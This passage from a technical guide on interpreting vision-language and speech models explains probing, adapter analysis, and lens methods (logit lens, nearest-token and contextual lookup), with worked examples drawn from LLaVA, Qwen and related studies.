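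A probe can also score well when the system hasn't worked out the answer. The standard precaution is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, where it should do no better than guessing, but this doesn't catch every shortcut. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-VL-8B on simple diagrams of coloured nodes joined by arrows. Their pilot probes scored almost perfectly on some patches by detecting whatever colour was there, without establishing that it belonged to the node in question. The researchers added diagrams without that node, with "absent" as the correct label, and the shortcut stopped working.

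After this correction, the probes could read about as much at the language model's input as at the end of the encoder, so this adapter seemed to preserve the information they could read. But Qwen3-VL named an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The probes could read little about direction from single image patches. They could read much more at the words in the question that named the two nodes, which suggests that the language model had collected the information there and then failed to use it. A developer who probes only the image positions would miss this. The scores at image positions may also be too high, because Yoshida and colleagues report the best patch in each layer, and the best of many patches will tend to beat guessing by luck alone.

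*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about object outlines builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. It is therefore safer to run the late probe at several layers than only at the last one.

The table below lists the main patterns and how to interpret them when a text-only run does no better than guessing. "Yes" means the probe clearly beats its shuffled-label control.

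| Encoder | Adapter | Late layer | Answer | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Wrong | The encoder missed the property, or the probe is too weak | A probe that keeps patches separate; a sharper picture |
| Yes | No | No | Wrong | The adapter lost the property or stored it in a form the probe can't read | A stronger probe; reconstruction of the encoder's vectors |
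| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | The language model didn't carry the property this far | Earlier layers; the positions of the question's words |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong | The language model holds the property but doesn't use it, or expresses the answer badly | Other wordings and answer formats; interventions on single vectors |
| No | No | Yes | Right | The early probes are too weak | A probe that keeps patches separate |
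| Yes | No | Yes | Either | The adapter probe is too weak, or image data enters by another route | A stronger probe; image vectors added in later layers, as in Qwen3-VL |

InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions, may express its answers badly. On common objects, a probe on its output reached 95.0 percent, while its written answers reached 70.0 percent.

### Information that the language model leaves unused

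In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case that the language model is the part that fails. They connected four image encoders to Vicuna, each through its own adapter, and trained only the adapters. They chose six tasks that a person can solve by looking. In the matching tasks, the system sees one picture with a marked point and another with four points labelled A to D, and must name the one that corresponds to the marked point.

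The researchers got answers directly from the encoder by comparing its vectors at the marked points and choosing the pair with the highest cosine similarity, which needs no training. For depth (which of two objects is closer), they trained a small network on the encoder's output. They then asked the complete system the same questions in words, once with the pictures and once with a blank image. The table gives the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

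| Task | Encoder alone (%) | Complete system (%) | Complete system, blank picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the odd object among 3D shapes | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

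On two of the tasks, the complete system did worse with the pictures than without them. Averaged over all four encoders, the complete systems scored 15 to 45 percentage points lower than the encoders read directly. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five tasks by that direct measure, but the system built on it was not the best on any task. A team that picks its encoder by the scores of complete systems may therefore reject the one that captures the most visual information.

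Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. Information loss along the way was unlikely, because direct comparisons of vectors on four of the tasks kept working through the adapter and most layers of the language model, with some sharp drops only in the final layer. Poor wording of the question explained little, because accuracy barely rose when they put up to ten vectors, trained on 1,000 examples, in front of the question. They also trained the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable parameters for each. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. It also increased the attention paid to the marked points and made the distribution of answers less like that of the blank runs.

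The test was harder for the complete system than for the encoder, because the researchers gave the positions of the marked points when they read the encoder, while the complete system first had to find small letters in the picture. That extra step may explain some of the gap, which fits the increased attention to the points after training. The language model in the main experiment had also never trained on images. But Fu and colleagues found the same general drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts together, so frozen parts can't fully explain it.

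The training experiment shows which part is most effective to repair, which may differ from the part at fault. For example, a language model can learn to use information that the adapter delivers in an awkward form. Still, the finding has support from more than one laboratory and generation of models. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that highlighting the image regions to which deep layers already attend improves accuracy in four model families without any training. The evidence must therefore have been available in those systems before the highlighting.

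### What the adapter does to distances

Li and colleagues measured the adapter itself in *Lost in Embeddings*, using LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They start from the idea that pictures with similar vectors before the adapter should still have similar vectors after it. For a picture x, let $N_{before}(x,k)$ be the k pictures in a collection whose encoder vectors are closest to its own, and $N_{after}(x,k)$ the k closest by adapter vectors. The nearest-neighbour overlap ratio is

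$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{before}(x,k) \cap N_{after}(x,k)|}{k}$$

Suppose k is 3 and the closest pictures to a photograph of a wren are A, B and C before the adapter, and A, C and D after it. Two of the three, A and C, are in both sets, so the ratio is 2/3. A ratio of 1 means all the neighbours stayed the same.

Li and colleagues averaged each image's vectors into one and computed the ratio on three image collections, with k set to 10, 50 and 100. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of their neighbours, with a maximum of 61.6 percent for LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth, so by this measure its adapter is by far the most destructive of the three.

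The researchers then checked whether the lost neighbours mattered. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they counted how often the top five results of a search for similar vectors included a bird of the same species.

| System | Average overlap ratio | Correct species in top five, before adapter (%) | After adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
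| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74 | 26.44 |

The search got worse by about a fifth in both LLaVA and Idefics2. (The paper's text gives LLaVA's loss as 41.4 percent, but that figure matches a different search measure in the appendix.) In Qwen2.5-VL, the adapter more than doubled the success rate while replacing nearly all the neighbours. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen's encoder kept learning alongside the rest of the system during training, and because the model merges adjacent patches.

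An adapter can change which vectors are neighbours without losing any information. For example, if three pictures have encoder vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the closest neighbour of the first is the second. If an adapter multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the vectors become (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the closest neighbour of the first is now the third. With k = 1, the overlap ratio for the first picture is zero, even though dividing the first coordinate by ten would restore the original vectors exactly.

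The ratio can also miss a real loss. If a 3 and an 8 differ in only one small coordinate, an adapter could delete that coordinate and leave every neighbour in place. The overlap would be perfect even though the digit was lost. Averaging over patches makes this more likely, since a digit may occupy only a few of the 576 patches.

### Why an adapter can't add information about the input

Qwen's adapter can't have added anything about the particular photograph, even if it seems to have added something about birds, because it receives only the encoder's vectors. If two photographs produce identical encoder vectors, the adapter must produce identical outputs for them, and no later stage can tell them apart unless it has another source of information about them. The adapter can also map different vectors to the same output, which permanently loses the difference between them.

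Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality,

$$I(X;P) \le I(X;V)$$

where X is the input, V the encoder's vectors and P the adapter vectors. The quantity I(X;V), called mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about X, in bits, that comes from knowing V. The two sides are equal when the adapter vectors retain everything that the encoder's vectors reveal about the input.

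An adapter can still make information easier to use. Before Qwen's adapter, differences in background or lighting may have dominated the distances between the vectors for bird photographs. The adapter's weights, which reflect what was generally useful to distinguish in the training data, may have enlarged the differences between species. A probe can also score higher after the adapter than before it because the same information has become easier to read. On relative position, InstructBLIP's probe scored 50.4 percent before the adapter and 57.0 percent after it.

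### Reconstructing the encoder's vectors patch by patch

If a second network can recover the encoder's vectors from the adapter's output, the adapter hasn't lost them. Li and colleagues trained such a network for each system. For the patch in row i and column j, the error is

$$L_{ij} = \lVert v_{ij} - f(p)_{ij} \rVert^2$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the encoder's vector for the patch, p is the complete adapter output and f is the reconstruction network. The training minimises the sum over all patches and pictures. Afterwards, the error for each patch can serve as a map of the places where recovery failed.

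On VizWiz photographs, the average reconstruction error was 0.115 for LLaVA, 0.907 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. A low error is strong evidence that the adapter preserved the information in the encoder's vectors, because the reconstruction network could not have recovered them without it. A high error is ambiguous, since either the adapter or the reconstruction network may have failed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The choice of reconstruction network alone can change the error substantially. In a test that kept LLaVA's adapter unchanged, the error on VizWiz was 0.050 with a simple feed-forward network and 0.237 with a larger transformer.

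The Qwen2.5-VL figure looks especially doubtful. The researchers scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation before training, so a network that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1, if the error is averaged over the numbers in each vector. Qwen's error was 1.069 on all five image collections. The most natural explanation is that the reconstruction network learned almost nothing, in which case the figure doesn't show how much information the adapter kept.

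For LLaVA and Idefics2, the errors were somewhat related to performance. The VizWiz collection marks the region of each photograph that contains the answer. In LLaVA, larger errors in those regions went with less accurate answers, while larger errors elsewhere went with slightly better ones. Idefics2 did worse with larger errors anywhere, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. For individual pictures, the errors were only weakly related to caption quality. On one collection, the rank correlation was about −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation.

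Li and colleagues' main example is the photograph with the misread fifth number, an 8. Patches showing the 8 had some of the ten largest reconstruction errors out of 576, and the researchers suggest that the language model may have lacked the details it needed to identify the digit.

The map suggests that the adapter failed, but doesn't prove it. The error measures how much of the encoder's vector the network failed to recover, and that vector also describes colour, texture and surroundings, so the digit could have survived while the rest became unrecoverable. LLaVA's wrong answer, "18", contains an 8, so the digit may have reached the language model, which may have joined it to a neighbouring 1. The map also doesn't show that the encoder had distinguished the digit in the first place. To decide between these explanations, a developer would train digit probes on similar photographs and apply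 them to the patches that show the 8, before and after the adapter. If both probes output "8", the developer should examine the language model next. If only the encoder probe does, the developer should try a stronger probe on the adapter vectors before retraining the adapter.

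## Translating image vectors into words

A lens compares a vector with a large set of reference vectors that have known text and returns the text of the closest ones. It doesn't require labeled photographs, and it can find content that nobody thought to probe for. To train a digit probe, by contrast, someone has to suspect that digits are the problem and then label a few hundred photographs. The lenses in common use for image vectors differ mainly in their reference vectors.

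### The recipe and its three versions

Krojer and colleagues set out the steps that these lenses share. The investigator takes a vector h from one image position, either an adapter vector or a hidden state from some layer. The reference set is a list of vectors $r_1, \dots, r_N$, each with a piece of text $d_j$. A similarity function f gives every reference a score,

$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

and the investigator keeps the k references with the highest scores, usually five, and reads their texts.

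In nearest-token lookup, the references are the token embeddings and the score is the cosine:

$$s_j = \frac{h \cdot e_j}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

For one picture in LLaVA-1.5, comparing 576 vectors with about 32,000 token embeddings takes about 18 million cosine similarities, which a GPU can compute quickly. The comparison is most natural at the input, where the adapter vectors take the place of token embeddings.

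The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, uses the output layer instead. The score of word w is

$$s_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

where $u_w$ is the output layer's vector for that word and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output layer. Some researchers convert the scores into probabilities, as in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), to find how strongly a model connects each patch with a word such as "cat".

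The logit lens tends to fail on earlier hidden states because the output layer is built for ones that have passed through the whole model. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the patches of a plate produce uninformative words in the early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. The lens also lists predictions of the next word, which can differ from what a patch shows. When Krojer and colleagues gave a system a picture of printed words, contextual lookup returned "couch" for one of the vectors, while the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because "couch potato" is a common phrase. Training also never scores the model's predictions at image positions, so nothing forces the final hidden states there to produce words that describe their patches.

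An extension called the tuned lens is meant to work better at early layers. It replaces h with h + Wh + b, where W and b are trained for each layer so that the result predicts the same words as the final layer. Krojer and colleagues trained such corrections on 2,000 pictures for four systems. The share of readable vectors rose by 1.8 percentage points in one system and fell in the other three, in one case from 34.3 to 25.2 percent. *VisLens* (2026) nevertheless uses a tuned lens at image positions to locate an object in a large picture, which is an easier task because the user's question already names the object.

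Contextual lookup, the method that Krojer and colleagues published as LatentLens, uses hidden states of words in real sentences as references. The score is

$$s_{j,t,\ell} = \cos\left(h,\, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of word t in sentence j after layer ℓ. The best match can come from a different layer than h. The lookup returns the matched word and its sentence, for example "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because attention in these models only reaches back to earlier positions, the hidden state at "clocks" reflects the whole phrase, but a match at "tower" would reflect only "stone tower". An investigator should therefore disregard everything after the matched word.

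| Lens | Reference vectors | Preparation | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-token lookup | One embedding per vocabulary entry | None | From the input to the middle layers, but only with some language models |
| Logit lens | One output vector per vocabulary entry | None | Late layers of most systems |
| Contextual lookup | Hidden states from eight layers, for words in about 3 million phrases | About 13 hours and 26 GB of storage for each language model | All the layers tested, less well in some larger systems |

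Running the language model takes only about two of the 13 hours, and building the index takes most of the rest. Once the index is built, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per picture.

### The LatentLens experiment

Krojer and colleagues compared the three lenses on 15 systems. They built nine by connecting each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B) to each of three image encoders (DINOv2, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from pictures with text). They trained only the adapter in these nine, using long captions, so the language model could not adjust to the vectors. The other six were finished systems with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

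The references came from 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that paid workers had described piece by piece. Each system's language model processed the descriptions, and at most 20 of the resulting hidden states were kept for each vocabulary entry at each layer.

They then drew 100 patches at random from 100 pictures and looked up five words for each patch with each lens, at the input and after several layers. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the words, using the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and an enlarged view of the box. It could classify a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to it, such as a mood or a function), global (visible elsewhere in the picture) or unrelated. A vector counted as readable if at least one of its five words was concrete, abstract or global. For contextual lookup,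 GPT-5 received the matched words without their full sentences, which had led it to make far-fetched associations.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by luck,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, here about 51 percent. The result was 0.68, which researchers usually describe as substantial. It still means that the judge differed from the humans in about one case in six. The humans were also the people who had designed the method, so the check shows that GPT-5 applied their standard much as they did, and a stricter reader might well have accepted fewer words.

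On average, contextual lookup made 68 percent of the vectors readable, nearest-token lookup 32 percent, and the logit lens 24 percent. In the nine purpose-built systems, contextual lookup mostly stayed between 60 and 85 percent at every layer. The logit lens stayed below 25 percent in the early layers. It rose to between 60 and 80 percent in the late layers of the OLMo systems, but three of the other systems had no such rise.

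The six finished systems varied much more. Contextual lookup averaged 86 percent on Molmo-7B-D and 78 percent on Molmo-72B, between 55 and 62 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33 to 35 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The paper's abstract says that most vectors are readable in all the models and layers studied, but that is not true of the last two. Contextual lookup still beat the other lenses on them, and Krojer and colleagues leave the reason for the drop to future work. Size alone can't explain it, since the largest system had the second-highest score. Before using the lens on a new system, an auditor should measure the share of its vectors that are readable.

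### Why input vectors match the middle layers

In all six finished systems, input vectors most closely matched words from a later layer, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. The layer varied between systems. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for input vectors came from layer 8, and from about that depth on, hidden states at image positions matched words from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 at every depth. In Qwen2-VL, the input vectors matched words from only as far as layer 4.

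Image vectors may enter the language model in a state that word vectors reach only after several layers, because the encoder has already done some of the mixing. The language model then changes them slowly. In the purpose-built systems, hidden states at image positions often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input vectors up to the middle layers, while at word positions the similarity had often fallen below 0.4 by layer 4.

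An experiment in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, which introduced nearest-token lookup under the name EmbedLens, supports this account. The researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the image vectors skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the vectors entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model. In another test, they shrank the adapter vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed the vectors about as much as they change word vectors, but the system understood pictures less well. The early layers therefore seem to add little to image vectors and can damage them.

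### How much the reference set matters

A lookup can return only words in its reference set, so Krojer and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking the set. They removed references at random and measured the share of readable vectors in three systems at four depths.

| References kept | Readable vectors (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4 |
| 1% | 67.3 |
| 10% | 72.5 |
| 100% | 71.6 |

With 1 percent of the references, the index takes up about 250 MB instead of 26 GB, and the score drops by only about four points. The score depends little on precision. A set a thousand times smaller must lack most specific words and contexts, yet more than half of the vectors still passed, because a broader word is enough to pass. Someone who needs to tell an 8 from a 3 can't rely on this result and should use a large set with many examples of both.

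Krojer and colleagues warn that their reference descriptions may work poorly for scientific images or for cultural settings that Visual Genome seldom covers. Nouns made up 45 to 50 percent of the matches, and they suspect this is partly because the descriptions favour objects over actions and relations.

### EmbedLens and the vectors that carry nothing specific

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* examines how a picture's content is distributed over its vectors. The researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined and named common objects. They grouped adapter vectors whose cosine similarity to each other was at least 0.9, then compared the groups across pictures.

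About 30 percent of the vectors in each picture fell into one group that was nearly identical from picture to picture. The researchers call these vectors dead. Nearest-token lookup returned only punctuation and word fragments for them, and the language model paid them little attention. A smaller group is called sinks, after positions that can attract a lot of attention whatever the input. Some sinks come from the encoder, where they stand out by their length, and others become sinks inside the language model. Both kinds are also nearly the same for every picture. The nearest token to the average encoder sink is "igh", and for the average language-model sink it is "jav". Dead vectors and sinks together make up about 40 percent of the vectors. The researchers call the remaining 60 percent alive, and only these carry information specific to the picture.

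They tested the classification by removing vectors before they entered the language model, an operation known as pruning.

| Vectors removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead vectors | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
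| As many others as there are dead ones | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the dead vectors raised the average by one point, almost entirely because the system got better at locating objects. Removing the same number of alive vectors lowered it by 2.6 points. This supports the distinction between dead and alive vectors, but the loss is small given that about half of all the alive vectors were removed, so many of them must repeat each other's content. A vector can therefore carry information even if removing it does little harm, which is why the result on dead vectors needs the comparison in the last row to be informative.

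EmbedLens sorts new vectors by their nearest token, so any vector closest to "jav" counts as a language-model sink. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in the same model, this shortcut mislabels many sinks as alive, because a vector's nearest token can differ from that of its group's average. Comparing each vector with stored averages of the four groups (dead, alive and the two kinds of sink) worked much better.

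Kim and colleagues also applied three existing pruning methods, each set to discard half of all vectors, and exempted one group of vectors at a time. Exempting the alive vectors improved scores by 1.1 to 1.3 percent on average. Exempting the dead ones made almost no difference with two of the methods, but improved scores by an average of 0.9 percent with the third, which otherwise removes especially many of them. They suggest that dead vectors matter as a group because there are so many that together they take up a good deal of attention. They caution that this is not evidence of hidden visual content. It does mean that a vector with no readable content can still affect the output.

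The 40 percent figure may not apply to other systems. The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports nearly the same groups in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, but no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

### Where the two studies disagree

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* concludes that nearest-token lookup consistently finds the right object labels in the early and middle layers of four systems. But Krojer and colleagues found the lookup weak, with averages of 11 to 35 percent on five of their six finished systems. Both studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of systems can't fully explain the different results.

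The main difference is probably the scoring rule. In the EmbedLens test, an object counts as found if its label is among the five nearest tokens of any vector in the picture. The same paper reports that only about 2 percent of the vectors inside an object's outline box return its label at the input, rising to about 10 percent after layer 7. If an object covers 50 patches, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of returning the label, the chance of at least one hit is

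$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower, but the example shows how a lens can find most objects while failing on nearly every vector. Krojer and colleagues scored each vector separately.

EmbedLens had to return the annotated name of the object, such as "dog", while the GPT-5 judge in the other study would also have accepted "furry", "brown" or "outdoors". This is probably why 2 percent of vectors succeeded in the EmbedLens study and 32 percent in the other, even though the EmbedLens study was otherwise more favourable to the method.

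The language model also makes a large difference. In the purpose-built systems, nearest-token lookup made 34 to 62 percent of the vectors readable with OLMo, 20 to 50 percent with Llama3 and less than 20 percent with Qwen2. Among the finished systems, the readable share reached 70 percent with Molmo-72B. Neither team applied the other's scoring rule to its own vectors, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

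The two papers differ more seriously over vectors that a lens can't read. EmbedLens treats dead vectors as meaningless, and its pruning results support this. Krojer and colleagues argue that unreadable vectors often need a better lens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of alive vectors (about 60 percent) is close to the share that contextual lookup could read, but nobody seems to have checked whether these are the same vectors. Krojer and colleagues did find that the best cosines formed two peaks in several systems, near 0.2 and 0.4 in the clearest cases, and suggest the lower peak may represent background.

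### What "readable" means

The LatentLens study counts a vector as readable if at least one of five retrieved words relates to the patch, its neighbours or something elsewhere in the picture. If each word had an independent 20 percent chance of being related, 67 percent of the vectors would pass, although four out of five words would be unrelated. Real lists are more consistent than that, but the 68 percent figure alone doesn't show that most of the retrieved words are related. Among the related words from ten of the systems, about 65 percent named something visible in the box, 19 percent were abstract and 16 percent referred to another part of the picture. The most common abstract words were "foreground" and "background".

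Two control experiments by Krojer and colleagues show how high the score can get without useful descriptions. After an adapter had trained for only 100 steps on 800 examples, 12 percent of its vectors were readable. Another adapter, trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, reached about 38 percent, compared with 72 percent for the caption-trained version. Its readable vectors repeatedly mapped to the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Caption training clearly makes more vectors readable, but an auditor should compare a system's score with a control like this one rather than with zero.

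Repeating the training with a different random seed hardly changed the share of readable vectors, but on average only 2.5 of the five words for a vector stayed the same. The new words were still close in meaning, so an investigator should look for the idea that the five words share rather than depend on any one of them.

Details in the retrieved sentences are even less trustworthy. Krojer and colleagues had a language model rewrite the phrases around matched words, keeping the versions that came closer to the vector. One phrase about a white and black building with a peaked roof had a cosine similarity of 0.415 with the vector, and "grand arched beige building" reached 0.463. The colour and roof in the first phrase came from the reference set, and the vector was not good evidence for either. In 50 matches that the researchers examined by hand, the words before the match improved the description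 in 64 percent and were misleading in 8 percent.

### Why a readable vector is not a full account

Even a good match, with a cosine of 0.4, leaves most of a vector undescribed, because only 16 percent of its squared length lies along the reference direction. EmbedLens used small pictures in which a whole object fitted into a single patch. The system recognised the object in six cases, and in five of those it also gave the right colour and number. The sample is tiny, but in those five cases a label naming only the object would have missed the colour and number.

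An answer can also depend on information in a vector other than the one being inspected. In one picture of a green 9, nearest-token lookup returned "9", "nine" and "number" for the patch, with no word for green at any layer, but the system still correctly called the digit green. When the researchers coloured the digit blue, the system still answered "green", and the answer changed only when they changed the colour around the digit. The reading of the patch was accurate, but an investigator who looked only at that patch would not have found the cause of the mistake.

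Information about position can be spread even more widely across the vectors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) exchanged the vectors of two coloured squares, one on the left and one on the right. This did not reliably reverse a system's answer about their order, but the answer did reverse when the strips of background around the squares were exchanged too. A map with one word per patch could look entirely correct and still omit the position information the system used.

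When the picture comes before the question, as in systems like LLaVA, a lens at image positions also can't show which details the language model selected for its answer. The hidden states at those positions can't depend on the question, so one reading can be reused for every question about the picture.

Readability also doesn't seem to predict how well a system performs. Krojer and colleagues had a language model rate their systems' captions from 1 to 10. Llama3 scored 4.5 with DINOv2 and 7.0 with SigLIP, even though 77 percent of the vectors in the DINOv2 system were readable with contextual lookup and only 62 percent in the SigLIP system.

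A plausible reading of a vector may also be unfaithful, as with the words nearest to Khashabi and colleagues' prompts. Krojer and colleagues tested whether readable vectors matter more than unreadable ones by setting 30 percent of one group or the other to zero and comparing the resulting captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

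### A procedure for one picture

For the VizWiz photograph in which LLaVA-1.5 misread an 8, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Save the 576 adapter vectors and the hidden states at the same positions after a few layers, for example 8, 16 and 24. Match each vector to its patch on the resized and padded version of the photograph that the encoder received. Counting from zero, vector i is in row ⌊i/24⌋ and column i mod 24.
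2. Build the reference set with the language model from the finished system, since its developers may have changed the weights. Krojer and colleagues did this for Qwen2-VL. Include all ten digits in similar phrases, with the digit at the end, so that none has an advantage.
3. Run a few hundred ordinary photographs through the system and store the average vector for each layer. In LLaVA-1.5, also store the averages of the dead, sink and alive groups, and use them to mark the vectors in the photograph that probably carry nothing specific.
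4. Look up the five closest references for each patch that shows the 8 and for the patches around it, at the input and at each saved layer. Record the words, cosines, source layers and phrases. Add nearest-token lookup at the input and the logit lens at the late layers as inexpensive cross-checks.
5. Edit the photograph so that it shows a 3 in place of the 8, and repeat the lookup. If the lens is picking up the digit, the reading should change at those patches and stay much the same elsewhere.
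6. Give the word lists to someone who has seen neither photograph and ask what the patches show. People who know the picture can find a connection to almost any list.

If the fifth step fails, the developer can't conclude that the digit is missing, because the lens may be too coarse to show it. A digit probe on the same patches is then the better test.

### Signs of a bad reading

The clearest warning is a list that stays the same when the picture changes. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, encountered this with a newer relative of the logit lens. Their lens first multiplies a vector by a matrix that estimates how small changes at that layer affect the final hidden states, then applies the output layer. At image positions, the same words tended to top the list for different pictures and pushed down the name of the object. The likely cause is a large component that all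 image vectors have in common. Huang and Wang therefore subtract an average over ordinary photographs before the lookup,

$$h' = h - \mu_\ell$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the average for layer ℓ. The averages from step 3 can serve the same purpose, and comparing the lists with and without the subtraction shows how much of a reading came from the common part.

Word fragments, punctuation and pieces of program code usually mean that the vector is a sink or dead, or that the lens doesn't suit the layer. In one randomly chosen example from Llama3 with DINOv2, nearest-token lookup returned "o", "k" and "Drawable" at layer 24, while contextual lookup returned phrases about a tan blazer, a grey coat and an off-white ski jacket. The contextual phrases are usable only for what they have in common, so they support "coat or jacket" but don't reliably indicate a colour.

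A fragment can also be a real word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that lenses limited to single vocabulary entries can return "black" from a text model when the vector represents "black hole". If the vector came from an image, a developer might think "black" referred to a colour. Contextual lookup reduces this problem because it can show the neighbouring words, but only if the reference set contains the full expression.

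Heat maps that colour each patch by its score for one word need a separate check, because a few bright patches may be mistaken for the location of the object. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the logit lens is often computed as a plain product, without rescaling, so very long vectors such as sinks dominate the map. If the bright patches disappear when investigators replace the product with a cosine, those patches marked the long vectors.

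## Reading vectors from speech and scientific encoders

A person can judge the words that a lens returns for an image vector in LLaVA-1.5 by looking at the matching patch. For a speech vector, an investigator can compare the reading with the recording's transcript. Matching vectors to spoken words is difficult, though, because each vector covers a fixed length of time and words vary in length. Readings from star spectra and protein sequences are even harder to check, since everyday words describe little of what these data contain.

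### Three speech systems and four verdicts

Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, applied nearest-token lookup to three systems that take in speech. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use encoders from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained to transcribe many languages and translate them into English. Phi-4-Multimodal uses an encoder trained only to transcribe. One adapter vector covers 340 milliseconds of speech in SALMONN, 80 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 40 in Qwen2-Audio. A 400-millisecond word therefore gets one or two vectors in SALMONN and about ten in Qwen2-Audio.

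The researchers took 1,000 recorded sentences in each of 12 languages. Alignment software, which matches a known transcript to its recording, gave the start and end of every word, and they assigned each adapter vector to the word it overlapped. For each vector q they then looked up the token

$$\alpha = \arg\max_i \cos(q - m,\; E_i - m)$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of token i and m is the average of all the token embeddings. Subtracting m helps when the embeddings share a large common part. Suppose two tokens lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the adapter outputs (10, 0.5). The plain cosines are 0.999 and 0.989, which hardly separate the tokens. After subtracting the average, (10, 0), they are 1 and −1. This step doesn't remove a part that only the adapter vectors share, which is what Huang and Wang's correction for image vectors does.

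For each spoken word, Ògúnrèmí and colleagues compared the retrieved tokens with the transcript in a fixed order and stopped at the first success.

1. Transcription: a token is the spoken word itself.
2. Translation: a token is the word's translation into one of the three languages most common among the tokens.
3. Related meaning: a token and the word have a cosine similarity of about 0.54 or more in a separate collection of multilingual word vectors.
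4. Transliteration: the tokens, pronounced one after another, contain at least half of the word's speech sounds in the right order.

Words that failed all four tests stayed undeciphered. The paper works through the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi" ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday").

| Spoken word | Translation | Nearest tokens | Similarity in meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| il | he | a Russian fragment, "him" | 0.68 | Related meaning |
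| est | none | "him" | 0.17 | Unclear |
| mort | died | "him", "died" | not needed | Translation |
| à | in | "died" | 0.07 | Unclear |
| osaka | Osaka | "cal" | 0.14 at most | Unclear |
| mardi | Tuesday | "Sunday" | 0.74 | Related meaning |

Neighbouring words share tokens because a vector can overlap two of them. The lookup deciphered three of the six words, "him", "died" and "Sunday", from which a reader could guess the gist but would get the day wrong. The test accepts "Sunday" because weekday names have similar word vectors, but an auditor who needs the date should count "Sunday" as a failed reading. That reading doesn't prove that the system heard "Sunday". The lookup found nothing for "osaka", although a name is often the most important detail.

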